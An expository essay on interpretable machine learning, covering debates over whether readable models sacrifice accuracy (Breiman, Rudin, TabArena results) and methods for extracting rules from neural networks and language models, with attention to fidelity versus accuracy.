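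The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. In this subgroup, people given the short expert explanations did better on circuits than those who taught themselves (p = .046) and those given the automated explanations (p = .038). The automated explanations were longer and covered more, while the experts had concentrated on the central rule, so the result fits the idea that readers can take in only so much. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and they also divided people by reading time and problems by difficulty. With enough subgroups, some differences of this size will appear by chance, so another trial would have to confirm the result.

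The trial used language models from early 2025 or before, and today's may explain things better. But the people who received the best-rated explanations learned no more than those who received none, so higher grades from other models would not be evidence that a newer model explains things better.

### Whether small tasks can support the general claim

The chemistry trial succeeded, which is enough to show that a program can teach people something. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes the trial as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning and argues that such learning should be a central objective for AI systems that do research. It adds that different scientists may need different explanations. Ultra-strong learning is a reasonable aim, but the trials so far don't show that readable rules will usually teach people.

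Small artificial tasks are useful because the researchers know the right answers, participants start out equally ignorant, and the whole experiment fits into an hour. But the learned rules are always complete and correct, so the chemistry students never had to decide whether a rule was wrong, as someone overseeing a medical program would need to. The students also had training in logic and Prolog, and people without it might have found the same four rules much harder.

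The chemistry comparison was also rather easy for one group to win, because it was given the answer while the other group had to find it. A rule written by a teacher would presumably have helped just as much. That isn't a problem under Michie's criterion, which compares people who have the program's help with people who have only the data. But the usefulness of ultra-strong learning depends on problems where no teacher has the rule yet, and the researchers already knew the answer in all of these trials.

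The failures also may not carry over to serious subjects. Even if seven rules about noughts and crosses are too many for people recruited online, a doctor might still be able to learn the 160 conditions that AQ15 first learned for breast cancer, because a specialist can spend months on a subject and, like Michie's chess masters, already knows many of its patterns. The window's definition allows for this, since its bound on complexity depends on the group of people.

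The trials measured performance within minutes of the lesson, and none checked weeks later what people remembered. In a better test, researchers would teach working specialists something new about their own subject, compare them with colleagues who had studied only the cases, and test both groups again later. Researchers who taught chess grandmasters ideas from the program AlphaZero have come closer to this than those who used family trees or fruit.

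## Whether readable models are less accurate

Machine learning's turn to accuracy as the only criterion ultimately favoured statistical methods over those that learn rules, according to Muggleton and colleagues. The argument for dropping the readability requirement has four steps:

1. Requiring a readable model restricts what a program can learn.
2. The most accurate model often lies outside the restriction.
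3. Users need accurate predictions.
4. So accuracy should decide which model they get.

Requiring a model to be readable almost by definition restricts the choice of models. A program that can only choose small trees will never fit its training data better than one that can choose small trees or anything else. But it may do better on new cases, because it has less room to fit chance patterns. For example, AQ15's shortened rules for breast cancer were slightly more accurate than the full set. Whether the best model is usually unreadable, and whether users need only predictions, are empirical questions whose answers vary with the task.

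### Comparisons in the early 1990s

At a summer school in Belgium in 1991, researchers compared 19 learning methods on three artificial problems. *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) describes the problems, which use cartoon robots like those in the AQ example. Each robot has six attributes, whose values can be combined in 432 ways. In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In the second, exactly two of the six attributes must have the first value on their lists, such as a round head and a red jacket. The third uses another short logical rule, but 5% of the training examples were mislabeled.

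| Method | What it learns | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ17-DCI | rules | 100% | 100% | 94.2% |
| AQ17-HCI | rules | 100% | 93.1% | 100% |
| CN2 | rules | 100% | 69.0% | 89.1% |
| ID3 | decision tree | 98.6% | 67.9% | 94.4% |
| Backpropagation | neural network | 100% | 100% | 93.1% |

Only 142 of the 432 robots belong to the class in the second problem, so a program that always answered "no" would score 67%. ID3 and CN2 did hardly any better. AQ17-DCI succeeded because it could construct new attributes, including a count of how many of a robot's attributes had their first value. A robot belongs to the class if that count is two. The chess trees improved in the same way when people added subtraction, but AQ17-DCI constructed the useful attribute itself.

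These results don't show that readable models are less accurate, but they are also weak evidence about real data. The organisers built each problem from a short sentence, so each had a readable answer. Advocates of each method ran it themselves, and the AQ team reported only the versions of its program that suited each problem best.

The Statlog project used real data to compare 18 methods, including trees, neural networks and older statistical techniques. Michie and two colleagues published the results in 1994. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Breiman tested a later method, random forests, on four of the Statlog data sets, and it ranked first on all four. The next best method had an average rank of 7.3, so none of the original 18 was reliably near the top.

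### Breiman's case for accuracy

Leo Breiman was a Berkeley statistician who had helped invent CART, a widely used program for learning decision trees. In his essay, he mainly criticized other statisticians, who typically assumed that some simple formula had generated their data, then drew conclusions from the fitted formula without checking how well it predicted. He preferred the machine-learning approach, which treats the process behind the data as unknown and judges a model by its predictions on new cases.

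He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees, with some randomness in how each one is built, and lets them vote. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. These are some of the error rates he reported:

| Data | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass types | 30.4% | 22.0% |
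| Soybean diseases | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He advised people to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

He also argued that a readable model can be misleading if it predicts badly. In one example, the task was to predict which of 155 hepatitis patients would die, using 19 variables. Predicting that everyone would survive was wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression lowered the error rate to 17.4%, and its weights suggested that two of the variables mattered most. But a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives. A forest had an error rate of 12.3% and identified two different variables as important, either of which was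 nearly sufficient alone.

Another of Breiman's figures weakens his dilemma, though. When he gave logistic regression just one of the two variables the forest had identified, its error rate was 15.7%, better than with all 19. A model with one variable is about as readable as a model can be, and this one made only about five more mistakes per 155 patients than the forest. The forest was useful for finding the variable, but a readable model could then use it to predict almost as accurately.

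### Whether users only need predictions

In a lecture in Vienna in July 1994, the French machine-learning researcher Yves Kodratoff objected to the emphasis on accuracy. Kodratoff (1994), in *The Comprehensibility Manifesto*, says the only thing industrial applications of machine learning had in common was that users demanded results they could understand. He proposed that researchers stop giving "absolute supremacy" to accuracy and to the complexity of algorithms. He admitted that nobody understood comprehensibility, and wanted it to become a recognised research topic. In his summary of the lecture, he doesn't say how many applications he had looked at, or whether any user had accepted a less accurate program to get a readable one.

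Pazzani, Mani and Rodman made a similar complaint about data mining in *Beyond Concise and Colorful* (1997). They found that people understand learned rules better when the rules are consistent with what they already know, and designed a program to favour such rules. Favouring these rules might help people use the program's results, but it also makes the program less likely to correct their mistakes. Bloomfield had the same worry about experts approving rules that sounded plausible.

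In one of Breiman's consulting projects, an American organisation concerned with state courts wanted to know what caused delays in criminal trials and had no need for predictions. Breiman showed a large decision tree to a group of Colorado judges, and one of its branches identified District N as slow. On the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." Breiman thought the real goal in such cases is accurate information, and that a model doesn't have to be simple to provide it.

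Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when a model's test score leaves out something that matters in use. One example is a pneumonia model whose predictions would have been dangerous to use as a guide to treatment. He also mentions that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. For other tasks, such as reading handwritten postcodes, people may want only accurate predictions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that the field developed around such low-stakes tasks, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If that is right, many of them have assumed a loss of accuracy without measuring it.

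### When many models fit about equally well

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the idea that readable models are less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between readability and accuracy. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful attributes, such as a table of patients with columns for age and blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods her team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved accuracy much more than switching methods did.

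With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear model, and Breiman noticed that many of these models will usually be within 1% of the best. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events, and saw it as a reason to distrust explanations based on any one model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses the effect to explain why she expects one of the good models to be readable.

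Let L(f) be the error of a model f, and let f* be the best model in some large family F. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good as the best:

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε },

where ε is the extra error we are willing to accept. Rudin's argument then goes like this:

- Many outcomes are partly random. Two people with identical records may behave differently after leaving prison, and no model can predict the difference.
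- Complex models tend to fit this randomness in the training data and then do badly on new cases. Analysts have to use a simpler family of models, and a larger share of that family performs about equally well.
- When the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains whole neighbourhoods of similar models.
- Simple models can often approximate complex ones, as a smooth curve can run close to a wiggly one. A big enough neighbourhood is therefore likely to contain a simple model.

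This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The data must be noisy enough, and the simple models must be flexible enough to come close to the complex ones. A mathematically simple model, such as a smooth formula with 40 variables, can also be hard to read. A model in the Rashomon set may make the extra errors that ε allows, which could matter a lot to a bank with millions of customers.

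Breiman's error rates partly fit Rudin's account. The tree and the forest were almost equally accurate on diabetes, where the outcome is hard to predict, and far apart on letters and digits, where there is a definite right answer. Glass is an exception, since the forest was wrong 22% of the time and still did much better than the tree. But there were only 214 pieces of glass, so the errors may have come from too few examples rather than from randomness.

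Rudin also thinks that Breiman compared his forests with weak alternatives. CART chooses one question at a time and can miss a better tree of the same size. Newer programs can often find the best small tree within minutes. In 2001, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

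### Three rules for predicting re-arrest

Rudin's best-known example comes from CORELS, a program that learns short lists of rules. It looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of them. With data from Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute:

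```
if      age 18-20 and male                    -> predict arrest within 2 years
else if age 21-23 and 2-3 previous offences   -> predict arrest
else if more than 3 previous offences         -> predict arrest
else                                          -> predict no arrest
```

American courts often use a commercial score called COMPAS for the same purpose in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin reports that the three rules are as accurate as COMPAS, with similar rates of false positives and false negatives in Broward County. COMPAS also needs more entries, which creates more opportunities for typing mistakes. If 1% of entries are wrong and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

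The comparison has limited relevance to machine learning because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The example shows that a secret score with 130 inputs was no more accurate than three rules, but not that three rules can match the best opaque learning program. As evidence for that, Rudin cites other studies in which readable and standard machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well. Equal accuracy also doesn't make the rules fair. The first rule predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested again, even if this was his first offence, and anyone who reads the list can object to that.

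### The gap on tables today

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a public benchmark for predictions from tables. They went through 1,053 data sets from earlier research and kept only 51 that represented real prediction tasks. They rank methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Random forests with default settings are rated 1,000, and a method with a 400-point lead over another should win on about ten data sets for each one it loses.

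The main readable competitor is the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains, it predicts by adding up a separate contribution from each attribute:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + ...

Each f can be a curve of any shape, which a reader can see on a graph, such as one showing how risk changes with age. A linear model allows only straight lines. Rudin considers this restriction too limiting for most medical and criminal-justice problems, and thinks Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow for the same reason.

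*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the full TabArena ranking as of the end of October 2026, with 99 entries. CatBoost and XGBoost, two of the opaque methods in this selection, combine many trees. The last column shows how much lower the best entry's error was than the method's, averaged across data sets.

| Method | Readable? | Elo | Best entry's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
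| Kumo-Tabular | no | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned | no | 1,389 | 16.9% |
| XGBoost, tuned | no | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| EBM, tuned | yes | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, tuned | no | 1,138 | 23.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | yes | 949 | 34.6% |

The EBM should beat a random forest on about 62% of data sets, so a readable model has overtaken the method that Breiman gave an A+. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* also calls EBMs comparable to XGBoost, which is a bit generous, since XGBoost should beat them on about two-thirds of data sets. The difference in error is fairly small, though, with CatBoost's error roughly 5% lower than the EBM's on a typical data set.

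Kumo-Tabular's error would be roughly 82. It is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that learns from many tables in advance. It then takes the labelled examples from a new table as input and predicts the remaining cases without further training. A person therefore has nothing specific to the new table to read except the examples themselves. Such models are improving quickly. When Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena in 2025, foundation models did best on the smaller data sets, and now they lead the whole ranking. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a newer version of one of them, LimiX-2, has since moved to the top with a rating of about 1,998.

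These results count against Rudin's July 2025 claim that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems and can't. But Elo ratings can exaggerate the practical difference because they reflect the number of wins, not their size. On tasks that require predicting a number, the EBM is 1,290 points behind the leader, compared with 661 points in classification. Yet the gap between its error and the best entry's is smaller on the numerical tasks, at 16.9% compared with 22.7% in classification.

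On some noisy problems, the accuracy gap between readable models and others almost disappears. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares methods for identifying people with heart disease from survey answers. The EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and a foundation model called TabICL 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance that differences below 0.005 would not matter. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. But TabICL is an older model with a TabArena rating of only 1,303, so a current foundation model might do better.

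An EBM also isn't always the best readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods on 216 real data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, generally did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at classification, and the characteristics of a data set did little to predict which method would do best. Someone who tries one readable model and finds it inaccurate may therefore have missed a more accurate one.

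### Images and language

On Breiman's handwritten digits, a single tree had nearly three times the error rate of a forest, and a neural network designed for the task had a lower error rate than either, at 5.1%. Each picture consisted of 256 pixels. Whether pixel 137 is dark means nothing to a reader, and no short list of such questions is enough to recognise a 7 in everyone's handwriting. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks researchers can build some kinds of interpretability into them without losing accuracy. The difference is even greater in language, where no readable model translates or answers questions nearly as well as a large language model.

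Rudin attributes the contrast to noise, which is low in images because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. That explanation works less well for language, where many different words could come next in a sentence and large networks still do best. Whether the attributes are already meaningful probably matters more. A hospital's table has columns for things that doctors consider important, so people have found many of the useful attributes before any program starts learning. With pixels or raw text, the program has to find them itself, which may take millions of parameters.

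### What nobody has measured

The trade-off between readability and accuracy is large for images and language. On tabular data, it ranges from almost nothing, as in the heart-disease survey, to a lead for the best foundation models that many users would want. But these comparisons use a fairly loose standard of readability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* classifies EBMs as decomposable but not simulatable, because a person can understand each graph but can't add up 30 of them mentally. TabArena's EBM entries are even harder to read because each averages several copies trained on different parts of the data.

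None of the 99 entries in the October ranking is a single small tree or a short list of rules, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much accuracy people would lose by insisting on models that fit Michie's human window. Results from individual cases differ. Three rules were enough to match COMPAS's accuracy, but when Michalski's group shortened AQ15's rules for locating tumours, accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

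TabArena also leaves out data that change over time or differ between groups, such as patients from different hospitals. Cheng and colleagues report results from a second benchmark, BeyondArena, that includes such data. The only readable models in BeyondArena are linear, so it doesn't show how accurate an EBM would be on such data. Neither benchmark measures how accurate a doctor is when using a model, which matters more than the model's own accuracy if the doctor makes the final decision.

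Rudin has suggested two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would bar organisations from using an opaque model if an equally accurate readable one exists. This would bring back readability as a design requirement wherever it does not reduce accuracy. The weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable model is on the same task. They would have to try building one, and others could see how much accuracy the opaque model adds.

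## Rules extracted from neural networks and language models

An organisation that already has an accurate but opaque model can try to get readable rules out of it instead of starting again. In this process, called extraction or distillation, people run the model on many cases and then fit a decision tree or a set of rules to its outputs. The opaque model, known as the teacher, can label as many invented cases as they want, so they aren't limited to existing data such as the records of past patients.

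### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity, which measures how well extracted rules agree with the model, is easy to confuse with accuracy, which measures how often the rules are right.

Suppose a hospital's network sorts 10,000 patients into "ill" and "well" and gets 9,000 of them right. Rules extracted from the network have a fidelity of 95%, so they disagree with it on 500 patients. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right about each of the 500. The rules' accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 85%, if the network is right about all 500, to 95%, if the rules are. The fidelity would also be the same whether the 500 were scattered at random or included every patient with some rare condition.

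In practice, the disagreements are concentrated in cases the model gets wrong. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from language models trained for six yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting spam or sarcasm. Rules with 16 variables matched 88.8% of the models' decisions on average, ranging from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. But they matched only 66.2% of decisions on the 281 test cases that the models got wrong. The rules are therefore less faithful in the cases an auditor would study to learn how a model goes wrong.

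Gao and colleagues also refitted the rules to the correct answers instead of the models' answers, keeping the same variables. Fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%. Much of the agreement probably comes from easy cases that both the model and the rules get right, so a high fidelity score is weaker evidence about a model's reasoning than it seems.

Longer rules can usually match a model more closely. In an example in *ReasonX* (2026), a decision tree only three questions deep matches 92.1% of an opaque model's decisions, and a deeper tree would match more but give more complicated explanations. The extraction method also affects both fidelity and the number of rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two methods on a network that sorts scientific papers by topic. One reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while the other reached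 78.6% with 318.

### TREPAN

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described a program called TREPAN that treats the network as a black box and learns about it only by asking for its answers. It works like this:

1. TREPAN runs the network on all the training examples and uses its answers as the labels.
2. It picks the endpoint of the tree where another question could raise fidelity most.
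3. It chooses a question for that endpoint after looking at 1,000 or more examples. If too few real ones get that far down the tree, it invents others that fit the answers so far and has the network label them.
4. It leaves an endpoint alone once the network almost certainly gives the same answer to every case there. It stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

A question can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which packs more into each step. To rank the endpoints in step 2, TREPAN calculates

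priority = (share of cases that reach the endpoint) × (1 − fidelity there).

An endpoint's score is the share of cases that reach it multiplied by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. An endpoint that 40% of cases reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04, so the program expands it before one that 5% reach, with 50% fidelity, which scores 0.025. With a limit of 15 questions, the program may never return to the second endpoint, in which case the finished tree will disagree with the network on half of the cases there. This is a sensible way to raise average fidelity, but it tends to leave the errors in small groups.

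Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks. They compared it with C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, which learned trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
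| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference for promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins) could be due to chance. The promoter tree matched the correct answers more often than it matched the network it was meant to describe. The network was wrong on 9.4% of cases, the tree was wrong on 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. Both were therefore wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2, or about 3.8%, of cases, so the tree reproduced only about 40% of the network's errors. The same calculation gives about 83% for the voting task.

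Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and measured tree size instead. Their trees averaged between 9 and 12 questions, fewer than C4.5's on every task. But their questions were longer, and C4.5's trees contained fewer conditions in total on three of the four tasks.

### VIPER and formal checks

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, applied extraction to policies, which choose an action in each situation. If a decision tree is fitted only to the network's own games, one bad move can take it to positions the network would never reach, and it has no examples of how to recover.

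Their program, VIPER, deals with this by letting the tree play. It first fits a tree to the network's moves. The tree then plays some games, the network supplies the move it would have made in each position, and VIPER fits a new tree to everything collected so far. It repeats this up to 80 times and keeps the best tree. It also gives each position s a weight,

weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) for any action a,

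where V(s) is the reward the network can expect from that position and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it takes action a first. If every move is about equally good, the weight is close to zero. If a wrong move loses the game, the weight is large.

For the video game Pong, with the screen reduced to seven numbers such as the ball's position and speed, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that scored as well as the network. A similar method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. Balancing a pole on a moving cart took three nodes, which is a single question with two answers. Controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757, and the tree still did about 4% worse than its network.

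The researchers mainly wanted trees because a computer can prove things about them. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER found a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. The researchers then used Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, to search for any starting position from which the tree could lose. Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers traced this to a bad action in one region and corrected it by adding a question at the top of the tree. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

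A proof of this kind doesn't require a readable tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through VIPER's deep trees themselves, and 769 nodes are too many for Michie's human window. The Pong tree's small size did help with the repair, though, because someone had to find the bad action and decide what to do about it.

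### NeuroRule

TREPAN needed a purpose-built program to query the network, but a language model can now do this. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried 32 clinical models, typically for about 16 minutes each, and wrote a simpler substitute for each. Its substitutes were more faithful than an analyst's for 28 of the 32 models. They were least faithful for neural networks, where the average gap was equivalent to predicting a 57% risk when the network predicts 50%.

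Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, search for rules by imitating evolution. The program starts with 100 candidate rule sets and scores each by how often it agrees with a neural network. It combines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats this for 200 generations. One version also favors rule sets with fewer conditions.

They tested it on three medical tasks. The networks learned from patients whose measurements were all in the middle of the range, and the researchers then tested them on similar patients and on patients with extreme values. For comparison, they evolved rules directly from the patient data, without a network. These are the results when the middle group was 90% of patients and the program rewarded brevity:

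| Task | Patients | Network | Extracted rules | Rules from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | typical | 97.9% | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| | extreme | 88.7% | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Heart disease | typical | 88.0% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| | extreme | 74.4% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Diabetes | typical | 72.6% | 71.6% | 70.8% |
| | extreme | 69.7% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

The extracted rules were short, averaging 1.9 conditions for breast cancer, 6.5 for heart disease and 13.9 for diabetes. Without the reward for brevity, they had between 73 and 101 conditions. The short rules lost one or two percentage points of accuracy on typical patients but were more accurate than the network on extreme ones. The researchers picked each run's rule set by its accuracy on typical patients, which may slightly inflate those accuracy figures.

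Rules evolved directly from the data (last column) did about as well as those extracted from the network, which weakens the case for extraction. For diabetes they were also shorter, at 7.5 conditions. Extraction is more useful when the original data are no longer available. Kodavanti and colleagues tested this case by generating random patients for the network to label. Without the reward for brevity, accuracy on typical patients was 0.7 to 5.5 points lower than with extraction from real patients.

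Kodavanti and colleagues report the rules' accuracy but not their fidelity, which is how often they agreed with the network. We can still calculate an upper limit on fidelity. In the breast cancer test where the middle group was 80% of patients, the network classified 75.9% of extreme patients correctly and the short rules 92.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of those patients. Because the rules were so much more accurate than the network on these patients, they described it poorly.

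### Rules written by language models

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) uses a language model to write rules that then run without it. The model gets a description of the task and some labelled examples, and writes patterns that search text for particular sequences of characters. Ordinary code tests the patterns on examples held back from the model and returns the failures to the model, which writes corrections. The program accepts a correction only if it does not worsen the results on the held-back examples.

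The main task was finding personal information in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights so that someone could remove it. One learned rule matches "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash and two to four more digits, the court's format for case numbers. The system had 22 rules, and learning them took about 12 minutes and fewer than 20 calls to the language model. The rules processed a short passage in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with about 1,500 milliseconds for asking a language model directly.

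The rules did better than the language model on dates, quantities and codes, which follow regular formats, and worse on names, places and organisations. On 127 complete judgments, the rules found 71.9% of the personal information, while a neural network trained for the task found 91.9%.

People can correct the rules in plain English. Kovács and colleagues read the rules and noticed that the one for quantities was treating case numbers such as 1432/03 as fractions. They wrote one sentence telling the model not to do this, and one sentence about each of two other rules. One round of repair took 92 seconds. The score for quantities, which combines how many the rules find with how often they are right, rose from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100. The other two categories they commented on improved by 3.4 and 0.6 points, and one they had not commented on got 2.7 points worse. Scores vary by about three points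 from run to run, so only the improvement for quantities is clearly real.

These rules came from human labels, so they don't describe any model. But RuleChef can also learn rules from a language model's answers, which is extraction in the strict sense. In a test on bank customers' messages, it wrote 40 rules based on 50 of the model's answers. The rules could handle 48% of the messages in place of the model and were right on about 96% of those. The language model was right on about 98% of all messages.

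Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, work with more complex rules, for answering questions about pictures. Neural networks turn the picture and the question into facts, and logical rules work out the answer. The rules are in answer-set programming, a logical language in which a solver looks for a set of conclusions that fits all the rules. One of them is:

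```
state(T+1,ID) :- filter_green(T), state(T,ID), has_color(ID,green).
```

It means that if step T is to keep the green objects, every green object still under consideration goes on to the next step.

The researchers started with three complete sets of 56, 60 and 72 rules. They deleted every rule that mentioned one operation, such as counting or finding the shortest path on a metro map, and asked a language model to replace them. The solver checked that each proposal was valid, answered the current example correctly and didn't make any earlier answer wrong. Most models needed only two to six examples. The best, Gemini-3 Pro, restored accuracy to between 98% and 100% on average, and the weakest, LLaMA 3, to between 87% and 94%. Some models also wrote rules that did nothing, so the researchers wrote a program to remove them. GPT-4o added nearly nine such rules on average for one operation.

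These accuracy figures assume that the neural networks have read the picture and the question correctly. The rules also don't show how a language model itself would answer a question about a picture, because Eiter and colleagues asked for rules that give the right answers and tested them against those answers.

RuleChef is the only one of these three projects with a measured effect from people reading the rules, and those people were its developers, who knew the system well. Kodavanti and colleagues use the number of conditions as a stand-in for explainability, and Eiter and colleagues measure only accuracy and redundancy. Neither group tested whether outsiders could apply its rules or spot a mistake in them, although researchers have run such tests on planning strategies distilled for teaching.

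Such a test could well turn up problems, because short rules made of familiar words can still mislead. Gao and colleagues name each variable after a word that a model's internal activity points to. In the sentence "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the word "soooo" switches on the variable "amazing". A variable's name appears in the text only about 10% of the time, so a reader who took the names literally would often misunderstand the rule.

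### Reading the wrong object

Rules extracted from a model are distinct from the model. If a hospital keeps using its neural network and gives its safety committee the extracted rules, the committee is overseeing rules that don't make the decisions. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), which presents a tool for reading such rules, warns that the two differ and that people need to check the rules' fidelity to the model.

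In VIPER's simplified Pong, Z3 found a flaw in the tree that the original network didn't have. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't tell whether the network has other flaws. Someone who read the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly concluded that it had this flaw, and would have learned nothing about its actual flaws, if any.

Extracted rules can match a network on every test case but reach the same answers for different reasons. Suppose a network detects pneumonia partly from marks left by the scanner used on the sickest patients, while the extracted rules mention only shadows on the lung. The two may agree until the hospital buys a new scanner that doesn't leave those marks. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore adds a stricter test. Researchers disable the parts of the network that a rule doesn't mention, and the rule passes only if it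 still matches the network afterwards. This test requires access to the network's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

Another option is to design the network so that its rules don't have to be approximated. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extraction after training always leaves a gap in fidelity, and describes networks that people can read exactly as logical formulas if every unit meets certain conditions. This approach is closer to the original design requirement than to extraction, because it limits which networks can be trained.

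I think the objection holds against using extracted rules as the only way to oversee a model that stays in use. The rules can still suggest where to look. If the rules indicate that a network rejects loan applications based on postcode, an auditor can change the postcode on some applications and see whether the decisions change.

### When the rules can replace the model

The objection no longer applies if the rules replace the model, because people are then reading what makes the decisions. The rules' fidelity to the original model stops mattering, but they must be accurate enough to replace it. *Faithful to What?* (2025) gives an example of why fidelity and accuracy need separate checks. A simple linear model closely matched a neural network's predictions of medical insurance costs, but it did worse at predicting the actual costs.

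Extracting rules often loses little accuracy on tables of data. TREPAN's trees were between 1.4 and 3 percentage points less accurate than their networks. In *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), rules extracted from five versions of a network lost between 1.2 and 2.5 points. NeuroRule's short rules for heart disease would make about 12 more mistakes per 1,000 typical patients, but fewer on extreme ones. A hospital might accept that in return for rules its doctors can check, particularly if a doctor already reviews each case. A court that publishes its judgments could hardly accept RuleChef's misses, since a single overlooked name can identify someone.

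*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) argues for keeping the opaque model and explaining it. Its opaque model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a readable model. Predictions reconstructed from the explanations came close to the opaque model's. But that closeness is an average, like fidelity, so an overseer can't tell from it which cases the explanations get wrong.

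NeuroRule's results suggest that anyone prepared to replace the model with rules should also try learning them directly from the data. Extraction has a clearer advantage when the model contains information that the available data lack. RuleChef's rules for bank messages needed no human labels because the language model could already identify what customers were asking.

A system can also apply rules only to the cases they handle well and use the model for the others. In the bank test this would make nearly half the decisions readable and save the cost of calling the model for them. The rest would stay opaque, and they are probably the harder cases, where oversight matters more.

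Replacing all of a language model's judgment is harder, because something still has to turn the text into the variables that the rules use. Gao and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this, and their rules then matched the original models 93.3% of the time without having to run them. But the small network got all 16 variables right on only about 17% of texts, and a network of the same kind with no rules matched the original models 92.8% of the time. A person can read the rules that form the last step of such a system, but most of the processing happens earlier, in the neural network.

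## Learned knowledge written as programs

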